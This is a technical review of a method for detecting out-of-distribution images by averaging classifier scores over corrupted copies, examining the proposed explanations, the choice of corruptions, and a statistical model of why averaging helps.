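Regression toward the mean may not explain all of the larger confidence drop on overconfident out-of-distribution (OOD) images. Zhang and colleagues look for another cause in spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness changes across an image. A sky that fades gradually from light to dark is a low-frequency pattern, while the fine lines of fur or grass are high-frequency. The Fourier transform splits an image into striped waves of different widths that add up to the original. A low-pass filter keeps only the wide waves, which blurs the image. A high-pass filter keeps only the narrow ones, which leaves mostly edges and texture.

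### The frequency explanation

According to Zhang and colleagues, in-distribution (ID) images carry the evidence for their class in low frequencies. An out-of-distribution (OOD) image has no such evidence, so if CLIP gives it a high score, the score probably comes from high-frequency detail that happens to resemble a known class. They suggest that corruption mainly disturbs high frequencies, so the OOD image loses the detail that produced its score while the ID image keeps its evidence.

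Their Observation 3.3 puts this into a formula:

E[drop(x)] ∝ KL( f(Γ(c(x))) ‖ f(Γ(x)) )

Here Γ extracts the low-frequency part of an image, f is the model's prediction, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The formula therefore ties the confidence drop to how much corruption changes the prediction made from low frequencies alone. This doesn't fit the explanation, because if an OOD image got its confidence from fine detail and corruption removed only that detail, its low-frequency part would stay the same and the formula would give a drop of zero. The paper also describes Γ as simply the Fourier transform, in which case the formula means little more than that confidence falls further when the prediction changes more. Zhang and colleagues present the idea tentatively and report no measured values for the divergence.

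Their evidence is visual. They took a few unconfident ID images and overconfident OOD images, made copies with the contrast reduced at severity 4, and used a circular filter to split the originals and the copies into low and high frequencies. Objects are recognisable in the low-frequency parts of the ID images, but the pictures do not show what CLIP used. To find out, the researchers would have had to give CLIP each part separately and record its confidence.

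The maps of the regions that CLIP responded to have a similar limitation. In several OOD images, the strongest regions faded after corruption, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to misleading "textures and styles". But the maps only show where CLIP responded, and the same region contains both coarse and fine patterns, so they can't show which kind CLIP used. When an ID image with a high confidence score lost much of it, they attribute the loss to interference from the background. Because they have an explanation for either result, these examples can't test the theory.

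### What contrast and brightness change

The corruptions themselves provide a better test. Lowering the contrast moves every pixel towards the image's average m by the same factor a:

c(x) = m + a(x − m)

The Fourier transform is linear, so this multiplies every wave by *a*, whatever its width, and doesn't change the average. Raising the brightness raises the average but doesn't change the waves, except where pixels are already close to white and cannot get much brighter.

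Suppose a row of pixels has an average brightness of 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, with a slow wave of height 40 and a fine ripple of height 4. Suppose also that a blur removes most of the ripple.

| Version | Average | Slow wave | Fine ripple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 40 | 4 |
| Blurred | 100 | 39 | 0.5 |
| Contrast × 0.1 | 100 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Brightness + 30 | 130 | 40 | 4 |

Only blur selectively removes fine detail. Lowering the contrast removes 90% of each pattern, and in absolute terms it removes ten times as much from the slow wave as from the other.

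In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) subtracted each CIFAR-10 image from its corrupted copy and averaged the frequency spectra of the differences. For contrast and fog, the difference was mostly in low frequencies. For noise and many kinds of blur, a larger share was in high frequencies. Lowering contrast produces a difference that is a scaled-down negative of the image with its average removed, so it is mostly low-frequency because natural images have most of their energy there.

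Contrast at severity 4 was the best single corruption in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Averaging the original image's score with the score of a copy corrupted this way cut CLIP's mean FPR95 from 43% to 35%, while the best blur cut it to 38%. Impulse noise, which adds a lot of fine detail, made FPR95 worse at all five severities. Zhang and colleagues attribute failures to some corruptions damaging the meaningful content too much. That may be true, but without a separate measure of the damage, any failure could be explained this way.

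Lower contrast could still remove fine detail selectively, which partly defends the frequency explanation. Fine detail is usually weak to begin with, and image files usually store brightness in whole steps, so rounding can erase a fine ripple of 0.4 steps while a slow wave of 4 steps survives. A network may also ignore signals below a certain strength. Detection results are also only indirect evidence about confidence drops, since a corruption can improve the average for other reasons.

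### Evidence in both frequency bands

The explanation also assumes that classifying ID images doesn't depend much on high frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on heavily filtered images. Accuracy was above 30% with only low frequencies, which left blobs of colour, and reached 50% with only high frequencies, which people could hardly see. Fine detail therefore contains a lot of evidence about known classes, although an ordinary network may not use all of it.

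They also trained ResNet-50 networks with milder filters applied to the input and tested them on corrupted ImageNet images. The low-pass filter kept about 4% of the frequency components, and the high-pass filter removed only a narrow band that included the lowest frequencies. The table gives accuracy for each corruption, averaged over the five severities.

| Images | No filter | Low-pass | High-pass |
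|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76% | 71% | 75% |
| Lower contrast | 44% | 35% | 49% |
| Fog | 57% | 40% | 65% |
| Defocus blur | 50% | 58% | 44% |
| Frosted glass | 42% | 60% | 35% |

The network that relied on coarse structure was more accurate under blur but less accurate under lower contrast and fog. If ID images depend on coarse structure and overconfident OOD images on fine detail, lower contrast should affect the ID images more than the OOD ones, which is the opposite of confidence mutation. This is the strongest evidence against the frequency explanation for contrast, but it comes from the accuracy of ResNets on known classes, not from CLIP's confidence. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) found that the frequencies a model is sensitive to depend on its data, training method and architecture, so CLIP may behave differently.

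Frequency content alone does not determine how a network reacts to corruption. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with added noise whose average frequency content matched that of fog. Its accuracy in the heaviest fog was 46%, compared with 74% for a network trained normally.

In a more recent study, *Early High-Frequency Injection for Geometry-Sensitive OOD Detection*, Cheng, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared ID and OOD images directly. They filtered CIFAR-100 images (ID) and several OOD collections into frequency bands, ran each band through a network and measured how far apart the ID and OOD features were. Under four training methods, the features differed less in the low band than in the middle and high bands. This supports the idea that high frequencies matter for OOD detection, but Zhang and colleagues argue that fine detail makes OOD images look familiar, whereas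 here it helped to tell them apart from ID images.

Cheng and colleagues then gave the network an extra input channel containing fine detail. With a Mahalanobis score, FPR95 fell from 33% to 26%. A channel of low frequencies did nearly as well, at 28%, so most of the gain was not specific to fine detail. With the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the extra detail lowered FPR95 slightly but also lowered AUROC. Cheng and colleagues caution that their frequency measurements do not establish a causal mechanism.

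OOD images don't always have unusual frequencies. *Amplitude-Phase Recombination* (2021) compared the strength of different frequencies in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images and found no frequency band that separated the two datasets. An OOD image can resemble a known class at any frequency, including low ones.

### Reliance on texture

A related explanation is that overconfident OOD images have the texture of a known class but not its shape. Texture and high-frequency content overlap but are not the same, since the sharp outline of a bottle contains high frequencies and broad stripes are a low-frequency texture.

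The idea that networks rely on texture comes largely from cue-conflict tests, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane covered in clock faces. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that these images often spread the texture over the background as well, which gives texture an advantage over shape. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture but preserved edges. It kept only 28% when they cut the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which preserves texture but breaks up shapes. CLIP kept 95% in the first test and 76% in the second.

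CLIP therefore needs little texture to recognise known classes, which fits half of Zhang and colleagues' explanation. But a ResNet-50 had classified most of the test images very confidently, whereas confidence mutation concerns unconfident ID images. A label can also stay correct while confidence in it falls. And the smoothing left about half of the high-frequency energy, so the result does not show that CLIP can recognise these classes without fine detail.

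*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found instead that ordinary networks mostly followed texture in a cue-conflict test, while networks trained with guidance from language relied more on shape. Despite this disagreement, both studies suggest that language reduces reliance on texture. If texture causes confidence mutation, the effect should therefore be weaker in CLIP than in an ordinary ResNet-50. Zhang and colleagues' four-group comparison can't test this because it used only CLIP.

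Neither study tested OOD images. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (2026) describes a more suitable set of 300 images, which combine the shape of an unknown class, such as a knife, with the texture of a known one, such as a cat. It measures how often a model predicts the texture's class. Researchers could use these images to check whether smoothing the texture lowers confidence more than it does on ID images with similar scores.

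### Shrinking features

Another explanation is that a network's predictions often move towards one constant answer as its inputs become less like the training data, as Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. This answer is usually close to the best one the network could give without using the input. For a classifier, that means giving each class a probability equal to its share of the training data, such as 10% each for ten equally common classes.

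Each layer of the classifier multiplies its input by weights and adds constants learned in training. In the proposed mechanism, features of familiar images line up with the directions that the weights transmit strongly. Features of strange images line up less well, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer until the constants dominate the output. If the logits 4, 1 and 0 shrink by half, the top probability falls from 0.936 to 0.736. If they shrink to a quarter, it falls to 0.543, and if they shrink to zero, all three classes get 0.333.

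Kang and colleagues observed smaller features in the later layers for rotated digits, noisy CIFAR-10 images, and sketches and artistic versions of ImageNet classes. They also proved a version of the result for simplified ReLU networks. Rotated digits and sketches stay within the normal range of pixel values, so these findings need not conflict with two proofs about inputs far outside that range. Hein and colleagues proved that confidence approaches 1 when an input is scaled up without limit, and *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proved that large ReLU networks approach linear functions along any direction from the origin.

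The shrinkage explanation accounts for the effect of lower contrast better than the frequency explanation does, because lowering the contrast weakens the whole signal before it enters the network. It could also explain why some noise doesn't help detection. In a network that estimates age from faces, Kang and colleagues found that blur made the features smaller, but impulse noise made them larger and moved the predictions away from the constant. They suspect that the network processed the noise as wrinkles.

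Most of Kang and colleagues' strange images still belonged to known classes, so they were ID images under covariate shift. Their results explain why corruption lowers confidence, but not why confidence should fall more on OOD images. If an ID image and an OOD image start with the same logits and both sets shrink by half, their confidence drops are identical. The explanation works only if OOD features shrink faster, and none of these studies measured whether they do on images with matched scores.

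Halving CLIP's final image vector would not change the MCM score, because cosine similarity ignores a vector's length. Shrinkage could matter only in earlier layers, where the constants could change the final vector's direction.

### Telling the explanations apart

The remaining possibility is that OOD images are no more sensitive than ID images, and regression toward the mean produces the whole difference. Filters can help separate this explanation from the frequency and texture explanations. Among images with the same clean score, each explanation predicts which kind should lose more confidence once the difference expected from regression is subtracted.

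| Alteration | Frequency explanation | Texture reliance | No difference in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove high frequencies | OOD | OOD | Neither |
| Remove low frequencies | ID | Little difference | Neither |
| Shuffle pieces of the image | ID | ID | Neither |

Removing low frequencies is the most useful of these tests because it keeps outlines and fine texture but removes the coarse structure that the classifier's confidence on ID images supposedly depends on. Researchers can't derive a clear prediction from feature shrinkage by knowing only how the image was altered. To test that explanation, they would have to record feature sizes in each layer before and after corruption, and check whether features shrink more on OOD images than on ID images with the same clean score.

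Varying the contrast also provides a test. At zero contrast, every image becomes a uniform patch of its average colour. An ID image and an OOD image with the same average colour then get the same score, so if their clean scores were equal, their confidence drops must be equal. Any difference between their drops must therefore appear at intermediate contrast and vanish as the contrast approaches zero. Zhang and colleagues' four-group comparison used only severity 4, which is a single contrast level.

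## How is the averaged score computed, and with which corruptions?

CoVer needs a trained classifier, a detection score and a list of corruptions. It leaves the classifier's weights as they are. Zhang and colleagues write the method as an expectation over an expanded set of inputs, which in practice means the following steps:

1. Choose N corruptions, each with a type and a severity. The list stays the same for every test image.
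2. Apply each corruption to the test image x to make the corrupted copies c_1(x), …, c_N(x).
3. Run the classifier on the original and on every copy.
4. Compute the same detection score S for each of the N + 1 outputs.
5. Average the N + 1 scores.
6. Accept the image as ID if the average is at least the threshold λ, and otherwise reject it as OOD.

The score is therefore

S_CoVer(x) = (S(x) + S(c_1(x)) + … + S(c_N(x))) / (N + 1)

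The predicted class still comes from the original image alone, so the method doesn't affect accuracy on known classes.

Suppose a detector makes two corrupted copies of an ID image and two of an OOD image.

| Image | Original | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.523 |
| OOD | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.450 |

On the original scores, any threshold low enough to accept the ID image also accepts the OOD image. After averaging, the ID image scores higher than the OOD image, and a threshold of 0.50 separates them. But averaging can also cause a fragile ID image to be wrongly rejected. For example, an ID image with scores of 0.70, 0.35 and 0.30 would average 0.45, which is below the threshold.

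The threshold must also be set on averaged scores. Corruption usually lowers the scores of ID images, so a threshold set on clean scores would reject more than 5% of them. In the example, a threshold of 0.53 accepts the ID image before averaging and rejects it afterwards.

We can also write the formula in terms of the confidence drop:

S_CoVer(x) = S(x) − N/(N + 1) × (mean confidence drop over the N copies)

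For the OOD image, the mean drop is 0.225. Two thirds of that is 0.15, so the score is 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45. With twelve copies, the method subtracts 12/13 of the mean drop, and the original image has a weight of only 1/13 in the final score.

Some corruptions, such as noise and fog, are partly random, so the same image can get a slightly different average each time unless the user fixes the random seed.

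### Versions for other scores

S can be the MSP, CLIP's MCM score or the negative energy. It can also be the score computed after ReAct, DICE or ASH changes the features, in which case the detector changes every copy's features in the same way.

The choice of S affects how much a corrupted copy changes the average. If corruption halves the logits 8, 2 and 0, the MSP falls from 0.997 to 0.936, averaging 0.967, while the negative energy falls from 8.00 to 4.07, averaging 6.03. The negative energy is therefore much more sensitive to this change in the logits, but a single copy with an extreme energy can also dominate the average.

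Zhang and colleagues use a different construction for NegLabel and CLIPN, two detectors that give CLIP extra text to compare with the image. NegLabel adds a large set of negative labels, which are names of things outside the known classes. Its score is the share of the image's similarity that falls on the class names:

S_NegLabel(x) = P(x) / (P(x) + Q(x))

P(x) is the sum of exp(similarity/τ) over the class names, and Q(x) is the same sum over the negative labels. In the CoVer version, the original image meets the class names and the corrupted copy meets the negative labels. Each copy therefore contributes

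P(x) / (P(x) + Q(c(x)))

and the detector averages these values with the ordinary NegLabel score.

With the mixed version, a corruption that weakens all of an image's matches makes the image look more like a known class. Suppose P is 3 and Q is 1 for the original, a score of 0.75, and corruption lowers every similarity by the same amount, which halves both sums. The corrupted copy's usual score would still be 1.5/(1.5 + 0.5), or 0.75. The mixed version gives 3/(3 + 0.5), or 0.857, which raises the average to 0.804.

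Confidence mutation doesn't explain why this version should work, because the corrupted copy is never compared with the class names. The version helps only if corruption changes the negative-label matches differently for ID and OOD images, and the paper gives no separate reason to expect that. With this version, FPR95 fell from 36% to 26% on Places but rose from 21% to 29% on SUN, both of which are collections of scene photographs.

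CLIPN has a second text network trained on negated descriptions of the classes. For each class, it computes how strongly the image matches the negated description compared with the ordinary one, and multiplies this by the class's softmax probability. It then sums these products over all classes. The total is high for OOD images, so a detector has to reverse it. Here too, CoVer uses the corrupted copy only for the negated descriptions.

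### Picking corruptions with house numbers

Zhang and colleagues chose from 90 settings, which combine 18 corruption types with five severities. The types are the 15 main and four extra corruptions from Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark, except frost.

To choose among them, they measured detection on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs they treated as known OOD images. This step needs OOD examples, whereas the threshold λ can be set with ID images alone. The following results are for the MSP on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The paper doesn't give the corruption severities.

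| Corrupted copy | AUROC | FPR95 | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 13.8% | |
| Brightness | 98.8% | 6.4% | Yes |
| Fog | 98.8% | 6.5% | Yes |
| Motion blur | 98.6% | 7.7% | Yes |
| Spatter | 95.9% | 28.0% | No |
| Impulse noise | 94.7% | 29.7% | No |
| Snow | 89.4% | 56.5% | No |

The choice of corruption can halve the error rate or quadruple it. The house numbers were not among the four OOD collections in the main tests, so the selection did not use the test data. But they are an easy case for this network, since the MSP alone accepted only 14% of them, compared with an average of 67% across those four collections. A corruption that helps with house numbers may not help with images that are harder to reject.

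The selected corruptions also depended on the detector. The table counts one copy for each severity.

| Detector | Corruptions (severities) | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Contrast (3) | 1 |
| ASH | Brightness (1, 2) | 2 |
| CLIPN | Brightness (1), saturation (1) | 2 |
| NegLabel | Brightness, saturation (1, 2) | 4 |
| DICE | Brightness, saturation, fog, Gaussian blur (1, 2) | 8 |
| MCM | Brightness, saturation, fog, Gaussian blur, motion blur, defocus blur (1, 2) | 12 |

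ReAct, ASH and DICE ended up with different lists of corruptions even though they all ran on the same ResNet-50. So a user who changes the score can't assume that the old corruptions are still the best.

### Results for all 90 settings

Zhang and colleagues also tested every setting on CLIP, averaging the MCM scores of the original image and one corrupted copy. They used ImageNet as ID and four OOD datasets: iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. Scoring the original image alone gave a mean FPR95 of 42.7%. The table gives the mean FPR95 for some of the corruptions.

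| Corruption | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 41.6% | 40.7% | 38.7% | 35.3% | 37.0% |
| Fog | 39.7% | 39.2% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 36.9% |
| Defocus blur | 38.1% | 37.6% | 38.6% | 39.8% | 41.4% |
| Brightness | 41.5% | 41.2% | 41.2% | 40.8% | 40.1% |
| Speckle noise | 43.1% | 42.5% | 43.0% | 43.3% | 42.6% |
| Impulse noise | 45.5% | 45.3% | 45.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% |
| Elastic transform | 40.7% | 43.6% | 45.3% | 47.9% | 55.3% |

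The best severity depends on the corruption. Fog and brightness worked best at the highest severity, defocus blur at severity 2, and the elastic transform only at severity 1.

Of the 90 settings, 50 lowered FPR95 and 40 raised it. The mean FPR95 across all 90 is 42.3%, compared with 42.7% without any corruption. Picking a setting at random would therefore lower FPR95 by only 0.4 points on average, and nearly all of CoVer's benefit in this experiment depends on choosing the setting well. Mild corruptions are safer choices, with a mean FPR95 over the 18 types of 41.7% at severity 1 and 41.4% at severity 2, compared with 43.5% at severity 5.

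The best result, 35.3% for contrast at severity 4, probably overstates how well that setting would work on other images. It is the best of 90 results on the same test images, so part of its lead may be luck. Zhang and colleagues also used this setting in their four-group comparison, so their main evidence for confidence mutation comes from an unusually favourable case.

It also shows a limit of choosing with house numbers. Contrast isn't on the list selected for MCM, and the twelve copies on that list reached an FPR95 of 36.6%, slightly worse than one contrast copy. (The paper's headline result for CLIP is 34.9%, but it doesn't say which corruptions produced it.)

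Zhang and colleagues' results only partly support their view that the corruptions that most damage an image's content are the harmful ones. When they scored severity 5 copies without the originals, JPEG compression did less damage than contrast, with an AUROC of 80% compared with 74%. But when they averaged the copies' scores with the originals', JPEG compression raised FPR95 to 43.8%, while contrast lowered it to 37.0%. A user therefore can't tell from the damage to a copy's own score whether including the copy will help.

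### The best corruption depends on the OOD images

The means hide large differences between collections, as these FPR95 results show.

| Input | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original alone | 31.0% | 37.6% | 44.7% | 57.8% | 42.7% |
| With speckle noise (5) | 19.3% | 44.4% | 49.8% | 57.0% | 42.6% |
| With contrast (4) | 20.1% | 35.2% | 42.1% | 43.9% | 35.3% |

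Speckle noise did not change detection on average, but it gave the best result of all 90 settings on iNaturalist's plants and animals and made detection clearly worse on both scene datasets. Impulse noise at severity 5 had a similar effect, lowering FPR95 to 22.7% on iNaturalist and raising it to 50.1% on SUN.

Speckle noise therefore suits a user who expects mostly unknown plants, but not one who expects unknown scenes. Results on house numbers can't settle the choice, because house numbers are neither plants nor scenes. Contrast at severity 4 improved results on all four collections, which is a better reason to trust it than its low mean.

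### How many copies?

Zhang and colleagues also added corruptions one at a time, in two orders. At severity 2, one order was brightness, contrast, saturation, fog, Gaussian blur and motion blur. The other was defocus blur, motion blur, Gaussian blur, fog, saturation and contrast.

| Copies | FPR95, starting with brightness | FPR95, starting with defocus blur |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| 1 | 41.2% | 37.6% |
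| 2 | 40.5% | 37.7% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 39.0% |
| 4 | 38.9% | 38.0% |
| 5 | 37.9% | 37.2% |
| 6 | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The two columns differ because of the order of the corruptions. The first list runs from worst to best in the single-copy tests, so adding more copies seems to keep helping. The second runs from best to worst, so one copy seems to be enough. Both lists end at 37.5%, about the same as defocus blur achieved alone.

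At severity 1, adding one copy corrupted with defocus blur lowered FPR95 to 38.1%. Adding motion blur and fog copies lowered it to 37.8%, and with six copies it was 38.2%. Extra copies therefore mainly protect against a poor choice of corruption, and a user who already knows a good one gains little from them. None of these sets of mild copies matched the single contrast copy at severity 4.

### Running cost

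Processing an image and its N copies takes N + 1 passes through the network, so one copy doubles the work and the twelve copies selected for MCM multiply it by 13. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, one pass over the ImageNet images took CLIP 121 seconds on a single graphics card, so thirteen would take about 26 minutes. They consider the extra time worthwhile, which is reasonable for an occasional batch of images but less so for a camera that has to respond immediately. A system with spare capacity can process the copies in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work.

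The number of passes can underestimate the running time. Kalita and Singh measured a consistency score that needs seven passes and found that it took 7.9 times as long as one pass with VGG-16 and 15.2 times as long with MobileNetV2. Making the altered copies also takes time, which probably matters more for a small, fast network such as MobileNetV2.

CoVer requires no training. Zhang and colleagues compared it with watermarking, which learns a pattern to add to every image so that ID and OOD images are easier to separate. Learning the pattern took three hours for each pass through the training data, while CoVer with the MSP took ten minutes in total.

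### Choosing without out-of-distribution examples

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no standard way to choose corruptions other than using a validation set. Detectors have long had this problem. According to *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), ODIN's parameters were set with OOD examples, and later researchers instead used adversarial images, which are altered to mislead a classifier. *MetaOOD* (2024) notes that most ways of choosing among detectors rely on trial and error or rules of thumb.

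Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, tuned several detectors on different OOD collections and found that the choice of collection changed the detectors' ranking. They did not test CoVer, but they compared three substitutes for real OOD examples that could also be used to choose its corruptions: images of pure Gaussian noise, adversarial images, and classes held out from training.

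They held out some of the known classes at random, trained a new network on the rest, and treated the held-out classes as OOD. They repeated this with different classes and chose the parameters that worked best on average. For detectors with a single parameter, such as ReAct and ASH, no substitute was consistently best. The differences between substitutes were larger for VRA, which reshapes activations using three parameters. On a CIFAR-10 network, its AUROC for detecting images of house numbers was 75% after tuning on Gaussian noise, 89% on adversarial images and 91% on held-out classes.

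CoVer gives users more choices than VRA because they can combine any of the 90 settings. Tuning it on unrealistic images could easily produce a combination that works only on those images. Held-out classes seem the most promising substitute, but using them with ordinary classifiers takes a lot of compute. Mondal and colleagues needed 50 extra networks for CIFAR-10.

Holding out classes should take much less compute with CLIP, because its classes are just lines of text and removing some requires no retraining. A user with 1,000 classes could delete 100 names, treat images of those classes as OOD, and pick the corruptions that best separate them from the rest. But the held-out classes would often resemble the remaining ones, so this would mostly select corruptions suited to near-OOD images. None of the studies discussed here has tried it.

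Choosing the severity with ID images alone might give the wrong answer. Kalita and Singh used a separate set of ID images to choose among five strengths of their alterations, and chose the mildest in 40 of 42 runs. Stronger alterations lowered their consistency score's AUROC for finding wrong predictions from 90% to 76%. A user who chose CoVer's severity this way could end up with mild contrast, which barely helped CLIP, and miss the much better result at severity 4.

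Another option is to use the network to find the alteration. Chen and colleagues repeatedly adjust the pixels in whichever direction lowers the detection score, and keep the lowest score found. The user no longer has to choose between fog and blur, but still has to set the size and number of the steps. Each step also requires computing how the score depends on every pixel, which takes more computation than an ordinary pass through the network.

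The simplest fallback is to use a single corrupted copy of the image, with the brightness corruption at severity 1. Zhang and colleagues tried this with ReAct, DICE, one version of ASH, MCM, CLIPN and NegLabel. It lowered the mean FPR95 of all six, by amounts ranging from 1.1 percentage points for NegLabel to 8.5 for ASH. The improvement is modest for twice the computation, but the method needs no tuning.

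All six results use ImageNet as ID and the same four OOD collections, so it is unclear whether this default would work for other kinds of image. Kalita and Singh's measurements give some reason for doubt, because they show that a corruption's severity can depend on the kind of image. The same faint noise changed the predicted class of 2% of scene photographs and 22% of retinal scans.

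## Why can averaging help when the corrupted score alone does worse?

Reducing an image's contrast at severity 5 makes CLIP's score much worse at separating ID from OOD images. But averaging that score with the original image's score can separate them better than the original score alone. Zhang and colleagues measured this separation by AUROC, with ImageNet as ID.

| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Mean |
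|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 94.61% | 92.57% | 89.77% | 86.10% | 90.76% |
| Corrupted copy alone | 82.00% | 71.36% | 67.68% | 75.77% | 74.20% |
| Average of the two | 96.41% | 92.46% | 89.17% | 89.05% | 91.77% |

Averaging the scores of the original image and a badly faded copy gained 1.01 percentage points over the original score alone, though it did slightly worse on SUN and Places. The reported gain of 17.57 points is over the faded copy alone, which is not a fair comparison because nobody would use that copy in place of the original. For all 18 corruption types at severity 5, averaging beat the corrupted copy alone, but it beat the original for only five: brightness, fog, contrast, defocus blur and saturation.

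Averaging a good score with a worse one might be expected to weaken it, so even a small gain needs explaining. The iNaturalist results are more surprising. When the corruption severity rose from 4 to 5, the AUROC of the corrupted copy alone fell from 91.30% to 82.00%, but the AUROC of the average stayed about the same, at 96.37% and 96.41%.

### Two bell curves

A simple model accounts for most of this. Suppose the scores of ID images follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and the scores of OOD images follow another with a lower mean. Let Φ(z) be the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(−1) is 16%.

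In any bell curve, 95% of the values lie above the point 1.645 spreads below the mean. The threshold that accepts 95% of ID images is therefore

threshold = ID mean − 1.645 × ID spread

FPR95 is the share of OOD images above that threshold. Because the curve is symmetric, this share equals Φ of the distance from the threshold up to the OOD mean, measured in OOD spreads:

FPR95 = Φ((OOD mean − ID mean + 1.645 × ID spread) / OOD spread)

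With means of 0.70 and 0.40 and a spread of 0.15 in both populations, the threshold is 0.453. The expression inside Φ is (−0.30 + 0.247) / 0.15 = −0.355, so FPR95 is 36%.

A wider gap between the means lowers FPR95. A smaller ID spread also lowers it, because the threshold can then move up without rejecting more ID images. A smaller OOD spread lowers FPR95 only if the threshold is above the OOD mean, as it is in this example.

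The AUROC in the same model is Φ(gap / √(ID spread² + OOD spread²)), or 92% in the example. If the two spreads are equal, both measures depend only on the gap divided by the spread. We call this ratio the separation, and it is 2 in the example.

### Averaging narrows both curves

The gap of an averaged score is the average of the two gaps. The spread usually shrinks, because an image that scores unusually low on one copy often scores less unusually on the other. If both scores have the same spread and a correlation of ρ, then

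spread of the average = spread × √((1 + ρ) / 2)

The correlation has to be measured within one population, such as the ID images. Pooling ID and OOD images would inflate it, because ID images tend to score higher on both copies.

Suppose first that the corrupted score has the same gap and spread as the original, and that ρ is 0.6 in both populations. Averaging the two scores keeps the gap at 0.30 but reduces the spread from 0.15 to 0.134, which lowers FPR95 from 36% to 28%. ID and OOD images are equally sensitive to corruption in this example, so better detection after averaging is not evidence of confidence mutation.

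Zhang and colleagues also point out that averaging narrows the distribution of ID scores, and take this as a sign that ID and OOD images respond differently. But averaging two scores of equal spread narrows the distribution for both ID and OOD images unless the scores are perfectly correlated. The narrowing would indicate a difference only if it were greater for ID images.

Corruption usually shrinks the gap as well. The next table assumes that the corrupted score's gap is only 0.20.

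| Score | Gap | Spread | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 0.150 | 36% | 92% |
| Corrupted copy alone | 0.20 | 0.150 | 62% | 83% |
| Average, ρ = 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.134 | 41% | 91% |
| Average, ρ = 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.116 | 31% | 94% |

Including the same weak copy in the average makes detection worse at a correlation of 0.6 and better at 0.2. Averaging reduces both the gap and the spread, and the correlation determines which effect is larger.

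To find the break-even point, let r be the corrupted gap divided by the original gap. Averaging multiplies the gap by (1 + r)/2 and the spread by √((1 + ρ)/2). With equal spreads, the separation improves only if the first factor is larger than the second, which means

ρ < (1 + r)² / 2 − 1

The limit is 0.39 for r = 2/3, as in the table, and 0.125 for r = 1/2. If the corrupted gap is less than about 41% of the original gap, the limit is negative, so a plain average helps only if images that score unusually high on one copy tend to score unusually low on the other.

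### Checking the condition against CLIP

None of the studies cited here applies this model to CoVer, but the AUROCs that Zhang and colleagues report allow a rough test. If the spreads are equal, inverting Φ converts each AUROC into a separation, and the ratio of the two separations is r. The table gives these values for contrast at severity 5, along with the predicted AUROC of the average, assuming the two scores are uncorrelated.

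| | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Predicted AUROC of the average, ρ = 0 | 96.3% | 92.2% | 88.9% | 89.6% |
| Measured AUROC of the average | 96.4% | 92.5% | 89.2% | 89.1% |

On SUN and Places, the two collections where averaging lowered the AUROC, r is below 0.41. The model's predictions are within 0.6 points of the measured AUROC on all four collections. The correlation of zero is roughly the best-fitting value, not a measurement, but the fact that one value fits four different collections gives the model some support.

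The same calculation explains the odd result on iNaturalist. At severity 4, the measured AUROCs imply a correlation of about 0.37. The severity 5 copy is a much worse detector, but its errors have less in common with the original's, and the two effects almost cancel.

A low correlation favours averaging, but it also strengthens regression toward the mean, which can produce confidence mutation without any special sensitivity to corruption.

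### Unequal spreads act as weights

The calculations so far assume that the original and corrupted scores have equal spreads, but corruption can narrow or widen the spread. In a plain average, the score with the wider spread has more influence on the ranking. A detector that uses the corrupted score alone is unaffected, because rescaling the scores doesn't change the order of the images.

Used alone, the three corrupted scores in this table each have an FPR95 of 62%. They differ only in scale. The original score still has a gap of 0.30 and a spread of 0.15.

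| Corrupted gap | Corrupted spread | FPR95 of average, ρ = 0.2 | FPR95 of average, ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.075 | 28% | 38% |
| 0.20 | 0.150 | 31% | 41% |
| 0.40 | 0.300 | 38% | 47% |

At a correlation of 0.2, averaging in the narrow corrupted score improves on the original's 36%, while averaging in the wide one makes it worse. CoVer weights every copy equally and doesn't rescale the scores, so how much each copy influences the average depends partly on how the corruption changes the spread of its scores. This helps detection if the corrupted copies have tightly bunched scores, because the weaker score then has less influence.

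A narrower spread could also mean the correlation in the contrast experiment was not quite zero. If the corrupted scores had half the spread of the originals, the measured AUROCs would imply correlations between 0.07 and 0.22, which is still low for two scores of the same photograph.

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, worked out the best possible weights for a similar problem. Their detector uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. It combines the error in the cleaned-up image with a measure of how strongly the network's internal features react to small changes in the input. Write d for the original score's separation and d_c for the corrupted score's. In this notation, their theorem says that the best weighted sum has a squared separation of

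d² + (d_c − ρd)² / (1 − ρ²)

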